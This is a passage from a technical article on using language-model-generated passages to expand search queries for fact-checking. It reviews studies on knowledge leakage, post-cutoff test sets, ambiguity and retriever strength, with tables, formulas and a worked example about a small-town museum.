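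Discarding common words would not remove the error about Harsk. "Museum" occurs in 4% of the example store and "lighthouse" in 0.3%, so both stay in the query. Ranking words by their frequency in the generated passages is more useful. Of the ten passages in the last section, four mention the customs house and two the lighthouse, so "customs" would get about twice the weight of "lighthouse" if the passages were of similar length. But if every passage repeated a mistake from the training data, the false word would get the full weight.

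Jedidi and Lin used the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for every query and suggested adjusting them in future work. A smaller $\beta$ would be a sensible starting point for claims about obscure subjects, where the passage is less reliable, but their experiments did not separate familiar subjects from obscure ones. They also did not examine whether the gains came from models that had memorised the benchmark's evidence.

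### Searching with the claim as well

Good weighting offers less protection when the model's knowledge is out of date. Suppose the claim is that the Harsk museum closed after a fire in November 2026, and "fire" and "2026" each occur in 20,000 documents. If the query contains five copies of the claim, these two words give the news report about 39 points more than the museum's page. A model with an earlier training cutoff will write about galleries, exhibits and opening hours. If eight such words each occur in 5,000 documents, and appear on the museum's page but not in the report, they add about 42 points to the page, which puts the outdated page above the report.

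Both pages name Harsk, so they should stay near the top. But several of the 12 documents that mention the town may be guidebooks or tourist sites that describe the museum as it used to be. If the system passes only five results to the judging model, the report could be left out.

A developer can guard against this by also searching with the claim alone and keeping the best results from each search. Similarly, the system in *BIT.UA at BioASQ 14B* uses the generated passage for dense retrieval and the original question for BM25.

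*AstroGenesis* (2026), a system for searching astrophysics papers, gives a reason to keep the original query for the final ranking too. HyDE changed Recall@10 from 49.7% to 48.7%, and it significantly worsened the ranking when a question had a single target paper. The developers suggest that the added text may dilute the query's distinctive words or match plausible details in the wrong papers. When a question had several relevant papers, however, HyDE brought more of them into the initial pool. The developers therefore plan to use the generated passage to build a larger pool of candidates and the original query to rank them. For the museum fire, ranking by the original query would put the news report back above the pages about opening hours, if the report was in the pool.

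## Testing whether the gain comes from the model's memory

Most of the gains in the last section were measured on public benchmarks, whose evidence a language model may have read during training. Researchers call this knowledge leakage. A model that has learned the SciFact abstracts, for example, may write a passage that repeats the abstract the search is supposed to find. This kind of gain would shrink for the Harsk museum's founding date, which few training documents mention, and vanish for the fire, which none mention. But a passage can also help through its length and vocabulary alone, even if the model never read the evidence.

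### How often a passage repeats the evidence

Yoon and colleagues looked for leakage in 6,666 claims from FEVER, 693 from SciFact and 3,563 from AVeriTeC. Seven language models wrote the passages: GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash, two sizes of Llama 3.1 and two Mistral models. They ran Query2doc with BM25 and HyDE with Contriever, repeated the generation eight times and averaged the results. GPT-4o-mini then read the top five search results and chose a verdict.

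Both methods improved the search. With passages from GPT-4o-mini, Query2doc raised Recall@5 on FEVER from 31.0 to 36.4. The verdicts improved much less. Their macro F1, which accounts for both wrong and missed uses of each label and averages over the labels, rose from 54.0 to 55.6 on FEVER and from 32.0 to 32.6 on AVeriTeC.

To find out whether the passages reproduced the gold evidence, the researchers used an algorithm with three steps:

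1. Split the passage into sentences and delete any that copy the claim.
2. Have GPT-4o-mini compare each remaining sentence with each piece of gold evidence and label the pair "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral". Evidence entails a sentence if anyone who accepts the evidence must also accept the sentence.
3. Count the claim as matched if at least one pair has the label "entailment".

If the gold evidence is that the museum opened in 1958 in the former customs house, the claim counts as a match when a passage contains "It opened in 1958", but not when the passage gives only 1962.

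The share of matched claims ranged from 27.6%, for HyDE with Gemini 1.5 Flash on SciFact, to 83.5%, for HyDE with GPT-4o-mini on FEVER. FEVER had the highest rates overall. Its evidence comes from Wikipedia, which is common in training data, and Yoon and colleagues take this pattern as partial support for their method.

The table shows Recall@5 with passages from GPT-4o-mini.

| Benchmark and method | Share of claims matched | Claim alone, all claims | With passage, all claims | With passage, matched claims | With passage, unmatched claims |
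|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER, Query2doc | 75.8% | 31.0 | 36.4 | 40.5 | 23.8 |
| FEVER, HyDE | 83.5% | 26.8 | 37.3 | 40.0 | 23.4 |
| SciFact, Query2doc | 52.8% | 51.2 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 45.9 |
| SciFact, HyDE | 59.1% | 55.1 | 61.2 | 68.4 | 50.8 |

Verdicts on AVeriTeC followed the same pattern. With Query2doc, macro F1 was 38.3 on matched claims and 27.6 on unmatched ones. Without a generated passage, it was 32.0 across all claims. The gap between matched and unmatched claims appeared with all seven models and remained when the system retrieved ten results instead of five. Yoon and colleagues conclude that, on average, expansion helped only when the passage contained something that the gold evidence entails.

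### The missing baseline

This conclusion rests on scores from two different sets of claims. Query2doc's score of 23.8 on FEVER comes from the 24% of claims that did not match, but BM25's score of 31.0 comes from all claims. Neither the main results nor the appendix gives BM25's score on the unmatched claims alone. If those claims are harder to search for, BM25 alone might score 23.8 or lower on them.

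The published figures do limit the possibilities. Let $u$ be BM25's score on the unmatched claims and $m$ its score on the matched ones, both without a passage. The two must average to the overall score:

$$0.242\,u + 0.758\,m = 31.0$$

Each row below satisfies this equation and is therefore consistent with everything the team reported for Query2doc on FEVER.

| Unmatched claims without passage ($u$) | Matched claims without passage ($m$) | Gain on unmatched claims | Gain on matched claims |
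|---|---|---|---|
| 31.0 | 31.0 | −7.2 | +9.5 |
| 23.8 | 33.3 | 0.0 | +7.2 |
| 18.0 | 35.2 | +5.8 | +5.3 |

A passage that doesn't match the evidence does real harm in the top row, but in the bottom row it helps as much as one that matches. Yoon and colleagues' interpretation fits the top two rows, but their results don't rule out the third.

Unmatched claims are probably harder. One of the team's examples is a claim that US deaths "this year" were in line with recent years, without saying which year it means. The model wrote that death rates had stayed steady, but the gold evidence shows that far more people died in 2020 than in any of the five years before. A search using only the claim would also have trouble with the missing year.

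Some results in the appendix suggest that passages can help without matching. For four of the seven models, HyDE's recall on unmatched FEVER claims was between 27.5 and 30.4, above the 26.8 that Contriever reached on all claims. The clearest case is Gemini 1.5 Flash on SciFact, where 72.4% of the claims were unmatched and HyDE still scored 58.7 on them, against 55.1 for Contriever on the full set. If HyDE brought no gain on these claims, Contriever alone must have scored at least 58.7 on them, and therefore at most 45.7 on the matched claims. The claims at least partly covered by the model's memory would then have to be much harder to search for than the rest, which is possible but the opposite of what one would expect.

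### What counts as a match

The matching algorithm can also find a match where the model remembered nothing. When a claim is true, the gold evidence entails the claim itself, so any rewording of the claim counts as a match. Suppose the claim is that the Harsk Maritime Museum was founded in 1958, and the passage contains "The Harsk Maritime Museum opened in 1958". The filter deletes a sentence only if it shares about 95% of its pairs of neighbouring words with the claim. This sentence shares only four of the claim's seven pairs, so it stays and counts as a match, although the model could have copied the year from the prompt. If the claim gave the false year 1962, a similar rewording would not match. The matched group will therefore tend to contain more true claims than the unmatched one, which could affect both recall and verdicts.

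A match also needs only one sentence, and that sentence may not settle the claim. One AVeriTeC claim says that Ruth Bader Ginsburg fought cancer for decades before she died in 2020. Part of its gold evidence is that she was a US Supreme Court justice, so a sentence saying only that would count as a match.

Errors in the other direction are also possible, because a sentence that adds a correct detail missing from the gold evidence is no longer entailed by it. In the Ginsburg example, the model lists lung cancer in 2018 among her illnesses, a detail the annotators had not written down.

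Yoon and colleagues checked the algorithm by hand. Two of them read the Query2doc and HyDE passages for 500 AVeriTeC claims and marked those that contained all or part of any gold evidence. They agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa (which corrects for chance agreement) of 0.837. They found matches for 50.8% of the claims with Query2doc and 59.6% with HyDE, near the algorithm's 48.1% and 62.3% on the larger set. Verdicts were again better on matched claims. With Query2doc, macro F1 was 40.9 on matched claims and 27.3 on unmatched ones. This shows that the algorithm's labels are reasonable, but the human readers used the same loose definition of a match, and the comparison still lacks separate baselines for matched and unmatched claims.

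The error margins in the results are small, mostly between 0.1 and 0.7 points, but they only show how much the scores varied over eight rounds of generation. The scores could change more with a different set of claims, so the margins don't settle the question either.

The researchers did not trace any passage to a training document, and they do not claim a causal link between leakage and what the models wrote. They also note that a stronger labelling model would help, that their three fact-checking datasets may not represent other tasks, and that controlled studies with synthetic or new knowledge are needed.

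Even if leakage explains the whole gain on FEVER, the gain is useful to a developer whose users ask about subjects Wikipedia covers. The leakage result matters for the museum because Wikipedia doesn't cover it.

### Queries the model can and cannot answer

Abe and colleagues reported the baseline that Yoon and colleagues left out. They asked a language model each question without search and sorted the questions into "known" and "unknown" by whether the model answered correctly. Then they measured how well the search worked on each group, with and without expansion.

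They used the web searches in MS MARCO, the trivia questions in TriviaQA, the biomedical questions in BioASQ, and Natural Questions, which contains questions people typed into Google. For questions with short answers, the model's answer had to match the reference exactly. GPT-4 Turbo judged the other answers, and a query counted as known even if the answer was only partly correct. The table gives NDCG@10 for BM25 with Query2doc passages written by Llama 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The last column is the gain on known queries minus the gain on unknown ones.

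| Queries | Unknown, no passage | Known, no passage | Change with passage, unknown | Change with passage, known | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO | 27.24 | 20.05 | −1.13 | +4.00 | 5.13 |
| Natural Questions | 21.69 | 19.94 | +7.42 | +9.44 | 2.02 |
| TriviaQA | 22.07 | 22.45 | +3.18 | +3.93 | 0.75 |
| BioASQ | 57.36 | 39.66 | +1.55 | +1.09 | −0.46 |

On MS MARCO, the generated passages helped only when the model knew the answer. On Natural Questions, they helped by 7.42 points even when it didn't, nearly four-fifths of the gain on questions it could answer. A passage can therefore improve a search without containing the answer, presumably because it supplies related words.

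Each group needs its own baseline. After expansion, the unknown MS MARCO queries scored 26.11 and the known ones 24.05, but the unknown queries were already easier for BM25 before expansion. Their higher score therefore doesn't show that passages work better when the model lacks the relevant knowledge.

In three of the four sets, the unknown queries had the higher starting score. One likely reason is that a rare name makes a question hard to answer from memory but easy to search for, as with "Harsk". This can't be the whole explanation, because Contriever, which gives rare words no special weight, also started higher on the unknown queries in the same three sets.

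The last column is harder to interpret because a higher starting score leaves less room for improvement. On BioASQ, the unknown queries could gain at most 42.64 points and the known ones 60.34. Query2doc achieved 3.6% of the possible gain for unknown queries and 1.8% for known ones. Adjusting for the starting score makes little difference on MS MARCO, since one group lost points and the other gained them.

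With Contriever, the effect of the passages depended more on the model's memory. In all four datasets, the change in score was more favorable for known queries than for unknown ones, by margins ranging from 2.26 points on TriviaQA to 8.13 on BioASQ. On Natural Questions, the passages raised the score for known queries by 2.52 points and lowered it for unknown queries by 2.34.

The effect also depends on the kind of question. Abe and colleagues separated the "what" and "who" questions in MS MARCO from the "how" questions. When the model did not know the answer, Query2doc improved searches for the "how" questions but not for the "what" and "who" questions. They explain that an answer to a "who" question usually contains names, which search systems weight heavily, so a wrong name greatly harms the search. Most claims about niche facts resemble the "what" and "who" questions.

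NDCG@10 may exaggerate the harm for a system that passes on a long list of results. On the unknown MS MARCO queries, Query2doc lowered NDCG@10 but raised Recall@100 by 1.29 points. It retrieved slightly more of the relevant documents but ranked some of the best ones lower.

The grouping into known and unknown questions is rough. The exact-match rule counts a question as unknown if the model knows the fact but phrases it differently from the reference answer, which would make the groups look more alike than they are. The groups also differ in many ways besides the model's knowledge, so the last column of the table measures only an association. All four question sets are old enough that even the "unknown" facts may have been in the training data.

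### Why an instruction cannot recreate a cutoff

Two studies from 2026 suggest that telling a model to ignore everything after a certain date does not turn old claims into a valid test on new facts. If it did, any dated benchmark could serve as such a test.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine models more than 470 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, such as whether two countries would agree to a ceasefire by a given date. Some outcomes came before every model's cutoff and others after. The researchers told the models to use only what was known before January 2023. If this had worked fully, the models would have done equally well on both groups, but it closed only 48% of the gap in performance. It worked best on business questions, where it closed 91%, and worst on politics and geopolitics, where it closed 33%, perhaps because elections and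 wars receive so much coverage.

More than 98% of the reasoning texts contained no reference to anything after the date in the instruction. The forecasts still benefited from later knowledge, but reading the reasoning did not reveal this. Models trained to reason had a larger remaining gap than the others.

Li and colleagues also ruled out the possibility that the later questions were just harder. They used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (0 or 1). Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. Human forecasters scored 0.232 on the earlier questions and 0.243 on the later ones, while the models scored 0.11 and 0.24. On questions settled in the last three months of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data runs to about the end of that year, scored 0.136, and GPT-5.1, whose cutoff is September 2024, scored 0.204. The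 two models did about equally well on questions that were new to both.

Better instructions make a model more likely to ignore what it knows about later events, but they don't make it reliable. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, tested three models on questions whose answers depend indirectly on later events. When simply told to ignore those events, the models answered correctly 39% to 62% of the time. Asking them to state their cutoff and list relevant earlier facts before answering raised this to between 59% and 70%. In a simpler task, models had to deny that a historical event had happened when their pretended cutoff came before it. Llama 3.3 did so 72% of the time with the plain instruction and 90% with the best prompt. The researchers had already removed every event that the model could not date correctly, so its errors came from failing to suppress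 facts it knew. They warn that their method cannot guarantee true forgetting.

A further problem for search is that a model may write down the knowledge it was told to ignore. In one example from Asai and colleagues, a model was told to use only knowledge from before 2021 and asked whether El Salvador had adopted Bitcoin as legal tender. It wrote that the country's legislature had passed the law on 9 June 2021, then said that it had no information from after 2020, and answered "No". They count this as a success because the final answer is right for 2020. In query expansion, however, the whole text goes into the search, including the date and event that the model was told not to use.

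### Tests on documents the model cannot have read

The alternative is to use documents that did not exist when the model's training ended. *Better Together* (Shanian, Yi and colleagues, 2026) used about 512,000 synthetic documents from a fictional company. The dataset's developers released them in May 2026, after the mid-2024 training cutoff of GPT-4.1, which wrote the passages. The search system was strong, combining a dense retriever with a reranker, a model that reads the question and each candidate document together and reorders the results. The table gives Recall@10 for the fictional company and for two older question sets that GPT-4.1 may well have seen.

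| Search text | HotpotQA (2018) | AmbigNQ (2020) | Fictional company (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 87.7 | 79.5 | 34.3 |
| HyDE | 89.0 | 80.9 | 34.4 |
| Query2doc | 89.7 | 80.6 | 37.1 |
| Question reworded with synonyms | 86.1 | 81.7 | 37.2 |

Query2doc gained a statistically significant 2.7 points on documents that the model had never seen, so memory of the evidence cannot explain the gain. Searching with rewordings of the question worked just as well, which suggests that the benefit came from a wider vocabulary. HyDE gained nothing measurable on the same documents, although it had helped on both older sets.

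HyDE's average hides many gains and losses on individual questions. The plain search found no relevant document in its top ten for 283 of the 470 questions. HyDE found one for about 41 of these, but found none for about 42 questions where the plain search had succeeded. Query2doc gained about 42 questions and lost about 32. The loss figures follow from the published hit rates. These losses support the earlier advice to search with the claim alone as well.

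A fictional company is only a partial substitute for new real-world facts. Its documents probably describe ordinary business matters, which a model can imitate without knowing the company. A model can also write about a museum fire from general knowledge, but local history is less predictable. Synthetic documents may also read more like a model's own prose than a town council's minutes do.

Lei, Noei and colleagues (2025), in *Never Come Up Empty*, instead used 5,510 real questions about Java and Python, posted on Stack Overflow between May 2023 and December 2024. They searched a store of older answers from the same site. GPT-4o first wrote a hypothetical answer to each question. The system then looked for stored answers whose vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 to the hypothetical answer's vector, lowering the threshold by 0.1 at a time until it found something. Llama 3.1, with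 8 billion parameters, wrote the final answer from the results. GPT-4o scored it from 1 to 10 alongside the answer the asker had accepted.

| Threshold at which the search succeeded | Questions | Mean score, generated answer | Mean score, accepted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 39 | 6.44 | 5.03 |
| 0.8 | 1,720 | 6.20 | 4.91 |
| 0.7 | 2,456 | 5.60 | 4.69 |
| 0.6 | 1,181 | 5.50 | 6.10 |
| 0.5 | 108 | 5.13 | 6.34 |

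Over the whole set, the generated answers scored 5.76 and the accepted ones 5.04, but the generated answers scored lower on the 23% of questions with no match above 0.7 in the store. These questions are the most like the claims about Harsk. Always returning something gives the system text to read, but a claim checker would be better off treating a weak match as a reason to answer "not enough evidence".

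The experiment gives little evidence of how much HyDE contributed, because Lei and colleagues did not test the new questions with an ordinary search or with no search. They compared HyDE with an ordinary search only on 385 questions that GPT-4o had derived from posts already in the store. GPT-4o also judged answers that depended on passages it had written, and its scoring instructions rewarded detail, which favours a long generated answer over a brief human one.

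The earliest question dates from more than a year before Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, although Lei and colleagues describe all the questions as later than that release. A new question can also be about an old fact. In one of their examples, a programmer asks how to get a whole number out of a Java database result, which involves a feature that is decades old.

### A cleaner test

A developer can build a better test by combining parts of these experiments. People would write the claims from documents first published after the latest cutoff of any model in the system, including the dense retriever and the judging model. They would then alter about half of the claims to make them false. A margin of a few months after the cutoff is sensible because stated cutoffs are approximate.

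Language models are poor at writing claims that can't be answered from memory. In *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation* (2026), three models answered 31% to 78% of the questions in existing benchmarks without any documents. When the researchers simply generated new questions, the models could still answer 18% to 53%. A more careful method reduced the figure to 1.4% for GPT-5 on one benchmark, but it was still 13.5% for a Claude model. Whoever writes the claims, the developer should therefore ask the model about each fact several times without a search, using an open question such as "When did the museum close?" Claims that the model gets right belong in a separate group, because it may have guessed them or already learned them.

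Every document in the store needs a date. Old web pages are especially risky because the museum may have added a closure notice to a page it first published in 2015. The store should also leave out fact-checkers' articles about the claim, because in real use the system would have to reach its verdict before they appeared.

The developer then runs each claim through the same search system in three ways:

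- with the claim alone
- with the claim and a passage that the model writes about it
- with the claim and a passage about a similar but wrong subject, with the name changed

The last of these is a control. For the museum fire, the model could write about the closure of a museum in Velby, and software would then replace "Velby" with "Harsk". Without the name change, the test would mostly measure how strongly the word "Velby" pulls the search towards the wrong town. The control passage has the right name, form and general vocabulary, but its details are about another town. If it helps as much as the real passage, the gain comes from the form and vocabulary and should carry over to facts the model has never seen. If only the real passage helps, the gain depends on what the model knows about Harsk. That knowledge may still help with a new claim, for example by supplying the name of the museum's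 building.

The same three searches on older claims, both famous and niche, show how the gain changes with the model's knowledge. The measure is the one in the last column of the table of known and unknown queries, which statisticians call a difference of differences. With the MS MARCO figures from Abe and colleagues, it is:

$$(24.05 - 20.05) - (26.11 - 27.24) = 4.00 - (-1.13) = 5.13$$

This removes any difference in starting scores, but not differences in how easily each group can improve. Comparing two models on the same claims solves that problem, as in the comparison of DeepSeek-V3.2 with GPT-5.1. In an invented example, one model's training data ends in December 2025 and another's in September 2026. On claims about events from early 2026, BM25 reaches a Recall@5 of 55 with the first model's passages and 61 with the second's. On claims about events from 2020, the scores are 62 and 64.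 The newer model's passages are slightly better in general, which adds about 2 points, so its knowledge of the new events adds about (61 − 55) − (64 − 62) = 4 points. This estimate will be somewhat low if the newer model has seen only a few documents about those events.

The test needs more claims than most developers would expect. Suppose that each search either finds the gold evidence in its top results or doesn't. Let $d$ be the share of claims for which adding the passage changes this in either direction, and $g$ the net gain. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gain, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of claims must be about:

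$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \cdot \frac{d - g^2}{g^2}$$

In the fictional company's documents, Query2doc changed the result for about 74 of 470 questions, so $d$ is 16%. Comparing the gains of two groups takes about twice as many claims in each group as measuring the gain of one group.

| Gain, or difference between gains, to detect | Claims needed to detect a gain in one group | Claims needed in each group to compare two gains |
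|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 490 | 990 |
| 3 points | 1,390 | 2,770 |
| 2 points | 3,130 | 6,260 |

By this estimate, a test with 470 questions is barely large enough to detect a gain of 5 points and would often miss a true gain of 3 points. HyDE's failure to improve search in the fictional company's documents is therefore weak evidence that it has no effect there.

The claims also need to be about different events. Twenty claims about the museum fire rely on the same few news reports, so they provide little more information than one. Generating several passages for each claim reduces the effect of randomness in the model's writing, but it can't make up for having too few claims.

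## Other conditions that decide whether expansion helps

Whether a generated passage helps depends on more than the model's knowledge of the subject, as the tests of known and unknown questions showed. The same passage can improve a weak search system and harm a strong one. A passage can also steer the search towards a more famous subject with the same name, or fail because the documents being searched are a different kind of text. On some questions, a passage helps even if the model has never read the evidence.

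### How well the search already works

*When do Generative Query and Document Expansions Fail?* (Weller, Lo and colleagues, 2023) tested 11 ways of expanding queries or documents on 12 datasets with 24 retrieval models. GPT-3.5 wrote the added text. To limit computation, the study had each retrieval model reorder the 100 documents that BM25 ranked highest rather than search the whole store.

The table shows how HyDE affected the scores of three of these models. DPR is an early dense retriever, this version of Contriever was further trained on web searches, and MonoT5-3B is a reranker. Each cell gives NDCG@10 without expansion, then the change with HyDE.

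| Dataset | DPR | Contriever, further trained | MonoT5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search 2019 | 38.4, +18.8 | 62.3, +9.3 | 71.7, −4.0 |
| Questions about finance | 14.4, +3.6 | 29.6, −0.3 | 45.9, −14.7 |
| SciFact, refuted claims only | 33.9, −9.1 | 76.4, −0.9 | 82.1, −12.3 |
| Clinical trials (long queries) | 16.4, +0.3 | 26.7, +2.1 | 25.8, +4.2 |
| Half-remembered titles (long queries) | 13.4, +3.0 | 38.3, −9.4 | 39.5, −26.8 |

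The better a model did without expansion, the less it gained from it, and the best models usually did worse with it. Weller and colleagues advised developers to expand queries only for weak models or when the data differ greatly from the retriever's training data. They also read 30 cases in which expansion had lowered the score, and in 28 the added text had brought in irrelevant or wrong terms. In one, expansion added the phrase "Home Equity Line of Credit" to a question about using bitcoins as collateral, and a document about home loans rose above the right one.

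They named long queries as the exception, because a generated text often shortens them. Their figures support this only in part, since HyDE greatly lowered scores on the half-remembered titles. The SciFact row matters more for claim checking. Expansion lowered the scores of all three models, including the weak one, on claims that the evidence refutes, although this row covers only 64 claims.

This design also cannot show whether a passage would help find documents that BM25 missed, because the passage only reorders BM25's list. Weller and colleagues report the same pattern when the models reordered up to 10,000 documents, but a first search of the whole store is a different task.

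### Does the rule hold for newer retrievers?

In *Query Expansion Is More Than Generation*, Sun (2026) tested different ways of adding the same generated text to the query vector. Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, wrote the text in four styles, including HyDE and Query2doc passages. The main retriever was BGE-large, a dense model from 2023. Adding the text as the original papers prescribe gave a lower score than the plain query in 16 of 20 comparisons. The score was higher than the plain query's in all 20 when Sun encoded the query and the text separately and gave the text 15% of the weight.

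The table shows NDCG@10 for the HyDE passages. Sun's version of ordinary HyDE searches with the passage alone and leaves the claim out.

| Dataset | Claim or query alone | Passage alone | Passage with 15% of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 87.2 | 79.9 | 88.3 |
| Climate-FEVER | 36.6 | 27.2 | 37.0 |
| SciFact | 74.6 | 75.6 | 75.1 |
| Mean of 14 BEIR datasets | 53.9 | 48.9 | 54.9 |

Weller's warning therefore still applies to the usual methods, but a small weight turns a loss of five points into a gain of one. That gain is modest, given that it requires calling a language model for every claim.

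A low weight works because it limits how far the passage can move the ranking. If the claim is more similar to the right page and the passage is more similar to a wrong one, a 15% weight on the passage puts the wrong page above the right one only when the passage's similarity margin is more than 5.7 times the claim's (0.85/0.15). In the dense-search example about the lighthouse, the passage's margin was 2.5 times the claim's, so the Harsk museum would have stayed first.

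This remedy doesn't work for a reranker such as MonoT5-3B, which reads all of its input as one text and has no separate vectors to weight. Such a reranker should be given the original claim.

Weller and colleagues noted another difficulty: deciding whether to expand takes claims with known evidence, which a developer may not have. Sun proposes setting the weight from the first eight queries without any labels:

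$$\alpha = \frac{s_z}{s_q+s_z}\times\frac{c_z}{c_q+c_z}$$

Here $s_q$ and $s_z$ are the average similarities of the query and of the generated text to their own top results, and $c_q$ and $c_z$ are their average similarities to the ten documents that the query found. If the text's similarities equal the query's, each fraction is one half and the text gets a quarter of the weight. For HyDE, this rule beat the fixed 15% by less than half a point on average. The rule also gives every claim the same weight, so a passage about the Eiffel Tower counts as much as one about Harsk. Setting the weight separately for each query was no better overall, beating the shared weight in only 10 of 20 comparisons.

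Sun repeated the test with three writing models and three retrievers, including Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, from 2025. The automatic weight beat the plain query in 44 of 45 comparisons. With Qwen3-8B as the writer, the average gain on the 14 BEIR datasets was 1.2 points for Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B and 0.9 for BGE-large. With a writer of 1.7 billion parameters, both gains were 0.4. These results don't show how much plain HyDE would harm the best retrievers of 2026, because Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B is the smallest of its family and the comparison leaves out the ordinary ways of adding text.

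### Names that the retriever places badly

A search can fail on an obscure subject even when the query is perfect. Sciavolino and colleagues built the EntityQuestions benchmark in 2021 to show this. Dense retrievers did much worse than keyword search on its simple questions about uncommon people and places.

Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *With Argus Eyes*, looked for the cause in the document vectors. They randomly sampled Wikidata entries that have an English Wikipedia page, most of which are presumably little known. For each one, they used related entries as queries, such as Romanesque architecture for a church in that style. The retriever ranked the sampled entry among 799 unrelated ones, and a search counted as a success if the sampled entry came in the top 50.

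Contriever succeeded about 11% of the time, compared with about 6% (50 in 800) for picking at random. A simple model given only an entry's vector could also predict how often searches would find that entry, with correlations of 0.64 to 0.78 for the eight retrievers tested, which means that some entries sit in parts of the vector space that few queries reach.

The test is harder than ordinary claim checking. The query was the vector of a related subject's name, computed in the context of its Wikipedia paragraph, and the two subjects could be only loosely related. A claim that names the Harsk museum is much more closely related to the museum's page.

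A generated passage changes the query but not the document. If the model has learned that the museum occupies a former customs house, that detail can bring the query closer to the right page. If it has learned nothing about Harsk, it will write a paragraph that would fit almost any maritime museum. Adding that paragraph will only dilute the claim, which contains the name.

Taghavi and colleagues change the documents instead. Their system predicts which names in a document the retriever will handle badly, adds a description of each from Wikipedia, and stores the enriched version beside the original. This raised NDCG@10 by an average of 4.5 points across eight retrievers. The three benchmarks they used test reasoning rather than rare names, so the gain may differ for claims like those about Harsk. The museum also has no Wikipedia page, so a developer would first have to find the town website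 and then write the description from it.

### Names that several subjects share

Many claims have more than one possible subject. "Michael Jordan was born in 1956" is true of the computer scientist but not the basketball player. A model that writes a passage about this claim will probably describe the basketball player, and the search will then rank pages about him higher.

Abe and colleagues measured this effect on three datasets. In AmbigDocs, where several people, places or things share the name in the question, a question counted as highly ambiguous if it had at least four possible subjects. Web searches from TREC, an evaluation programme, counted if they had at least four subtopics. In AmbigQA, any question with more than one interpretation counted. The table shows Recall@100 and the change after adding a Query2doc passage written by Llama 3.

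| Dataset and search | High ambiguity, no passage | Change | Low ambiguity, no passage | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigDocs, BM25 | 60.0 | 0.0 | 76.9 | +1.8 |
| AmbigDocs, Contriever | 72.8 | −25.5 | 88.7 | −17.0 |
| TREC web searches, BM25 | 58.8 | −13.9 | 64.7 | −5.4 |
| TREC web searches, Contriever | 55.7 | −8.0 | 61.1 | −4.0 |
| AmbigQA, BM25 | 41.6 | +13.1 | 49.9 | +16.6 |
| AmbigQA, Contriever | 63.7 | +5.4 | 71.0 | +6.3 |

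The passage did worse for the more ambiguous queries in every row, although their scores were lower to begin with and so had more room to improve. The gap was small in AmbigQA, where only 23% of the ambiguous questions involve a shared name. The others leave the time or the type of answer unclear, and Abe and colleagues suggest that the relevant documents for these questions resemble one another.

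The NDCG@10 results are less consistent, and the TREC searches show why. With BM25, the passage raised NDCG@10 by 13.6 points on the highly ambiguous queries, while Recall@100 fell by 13.9 points. The passage probably moved pages about one interpretation to the top and pushed pages about the others out of the first hundred. This helps a reader who wants the common meaning, but a claim checker may need a different one.

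Abe and colleagues then ranked the possible subjects of each AmbigDocs question by Wikipedia page views. Expansion generally helped or did no harm when they counted only documents about the most popular subject, and the benefit shrank for less popular ones. The exception was a method that rewrites the question without trying to answer it, which helped at every level of popularity when used with BM25.

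Generated passages therefore work poorly for a niche subject with a famous namesake. Including a detail from the surrounding article, such as "computer scientist", often prevents confusion between the two, just as it helps with a claim that leaves out the town's name.

### Kinds of text, and finding versus ranking

HyDE depends on the model's passage resembling the documents in the store. *AstroGenesis* first tried it on a store of abstracts, which look much like the hypothetical abstracts the model wrote. Searching extracts of up to 5,000 characters from the full papers later worked better, but the model's abstract-like passages no longer matched the text being searched. The extracts contain measurements, methods and intermediate arguments that an abstract leaves out.

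They then compared searches with and without HyDE on 209 questions that each target one paper and 154 that each need several. The system first collects a large pool of candidate papers and then ranks them. Pool recall is the share of gold papers that enter the pool.

| Measure | One paper, no passage | One paper, HyDE | Several papers, no passage | Several papers, HyDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool recall | 96.1 | 94.1 | 92.0 | 94.3 |
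| Recall@10 | 80.3 | 74.4 | 49.7 | 48.7 |
| NDCG@10 | 67.7 | 58.6 | 44.1 | 44.7 |

In the single-paper test, the losses in Recall@10 and NDCG@10 were statistically significant, but the small loss in pool recall was not. In the multi-paper test, only the gain in pool recall was significant. That gain calls for some caution because the gold papers came partly from the system's own searches, and we cannot tell from it how many relevant papers the whole collection holds. Language models also wrote the questions and chose the gold papers in this test.

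The claim about the museum's founding date resembles the single-paper case because one page settles it, and the search only has to rank that page near the top. A claim that Harsk's museums have lost visitors since 2010 would need reports from several institutions, and a generated passage that mentions ticket sales, ferry traffic and school visits might help the search find more of them.

HyDE's designers matched the instruction to the type of document being searched. A developer who does the same would ask the model for a short local news report about the museum fire. But no single style will fit every document in a collection that mixes news, meeting minutes and web pages.

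### Claims that depend on an unnamed concept

The best evidence that memory doesn't explain all the gains comes from questions that share few words with the documents that help answer them. *BRIGHT* (Su, Yen and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,384 such queries in 12 datasets. Seven use posts from the question-and-answer network StackExchange. In these, a web page counts as relevant if an accepted or highly voted answer links to it and every annotator agreed that it helps the reader reason towards an answer. The other five cover programming and mathematics, where a relevant document might be a solved problem that uses the same theorem.

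Suppose someone asks why a metal bench feels colder than the wooden one next to it. The page that explains this is about thermal conductivity, a term missing from the question. A model that reasons about the question in writing will name the concept, and the search can then find the page. This still relies on the model's weights, but for an idea that appears in thousands of documents, so the model doesn't need to have been trained on that page.

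Su and colleagues found that adding such reasoning raised NDCG@10 by up to 12.2 points. *Are LLM-Based Retrievers Worth Their Cost?* (Abdallah, Holdcroft and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with 14 retrievers and reasoning by five language models. In the table below, ReasonIR and Diver are retrievers trained for questions of this kind, and GritLM is a smaller language model than GPT-4.

| Retriever | Question alone | With GPT-4's reasoning | With GritLM's reasoning |
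|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 14.5 | 27.0 | 19.4 |
| Contriever | 11.1 | 22.5 | 15.2 |
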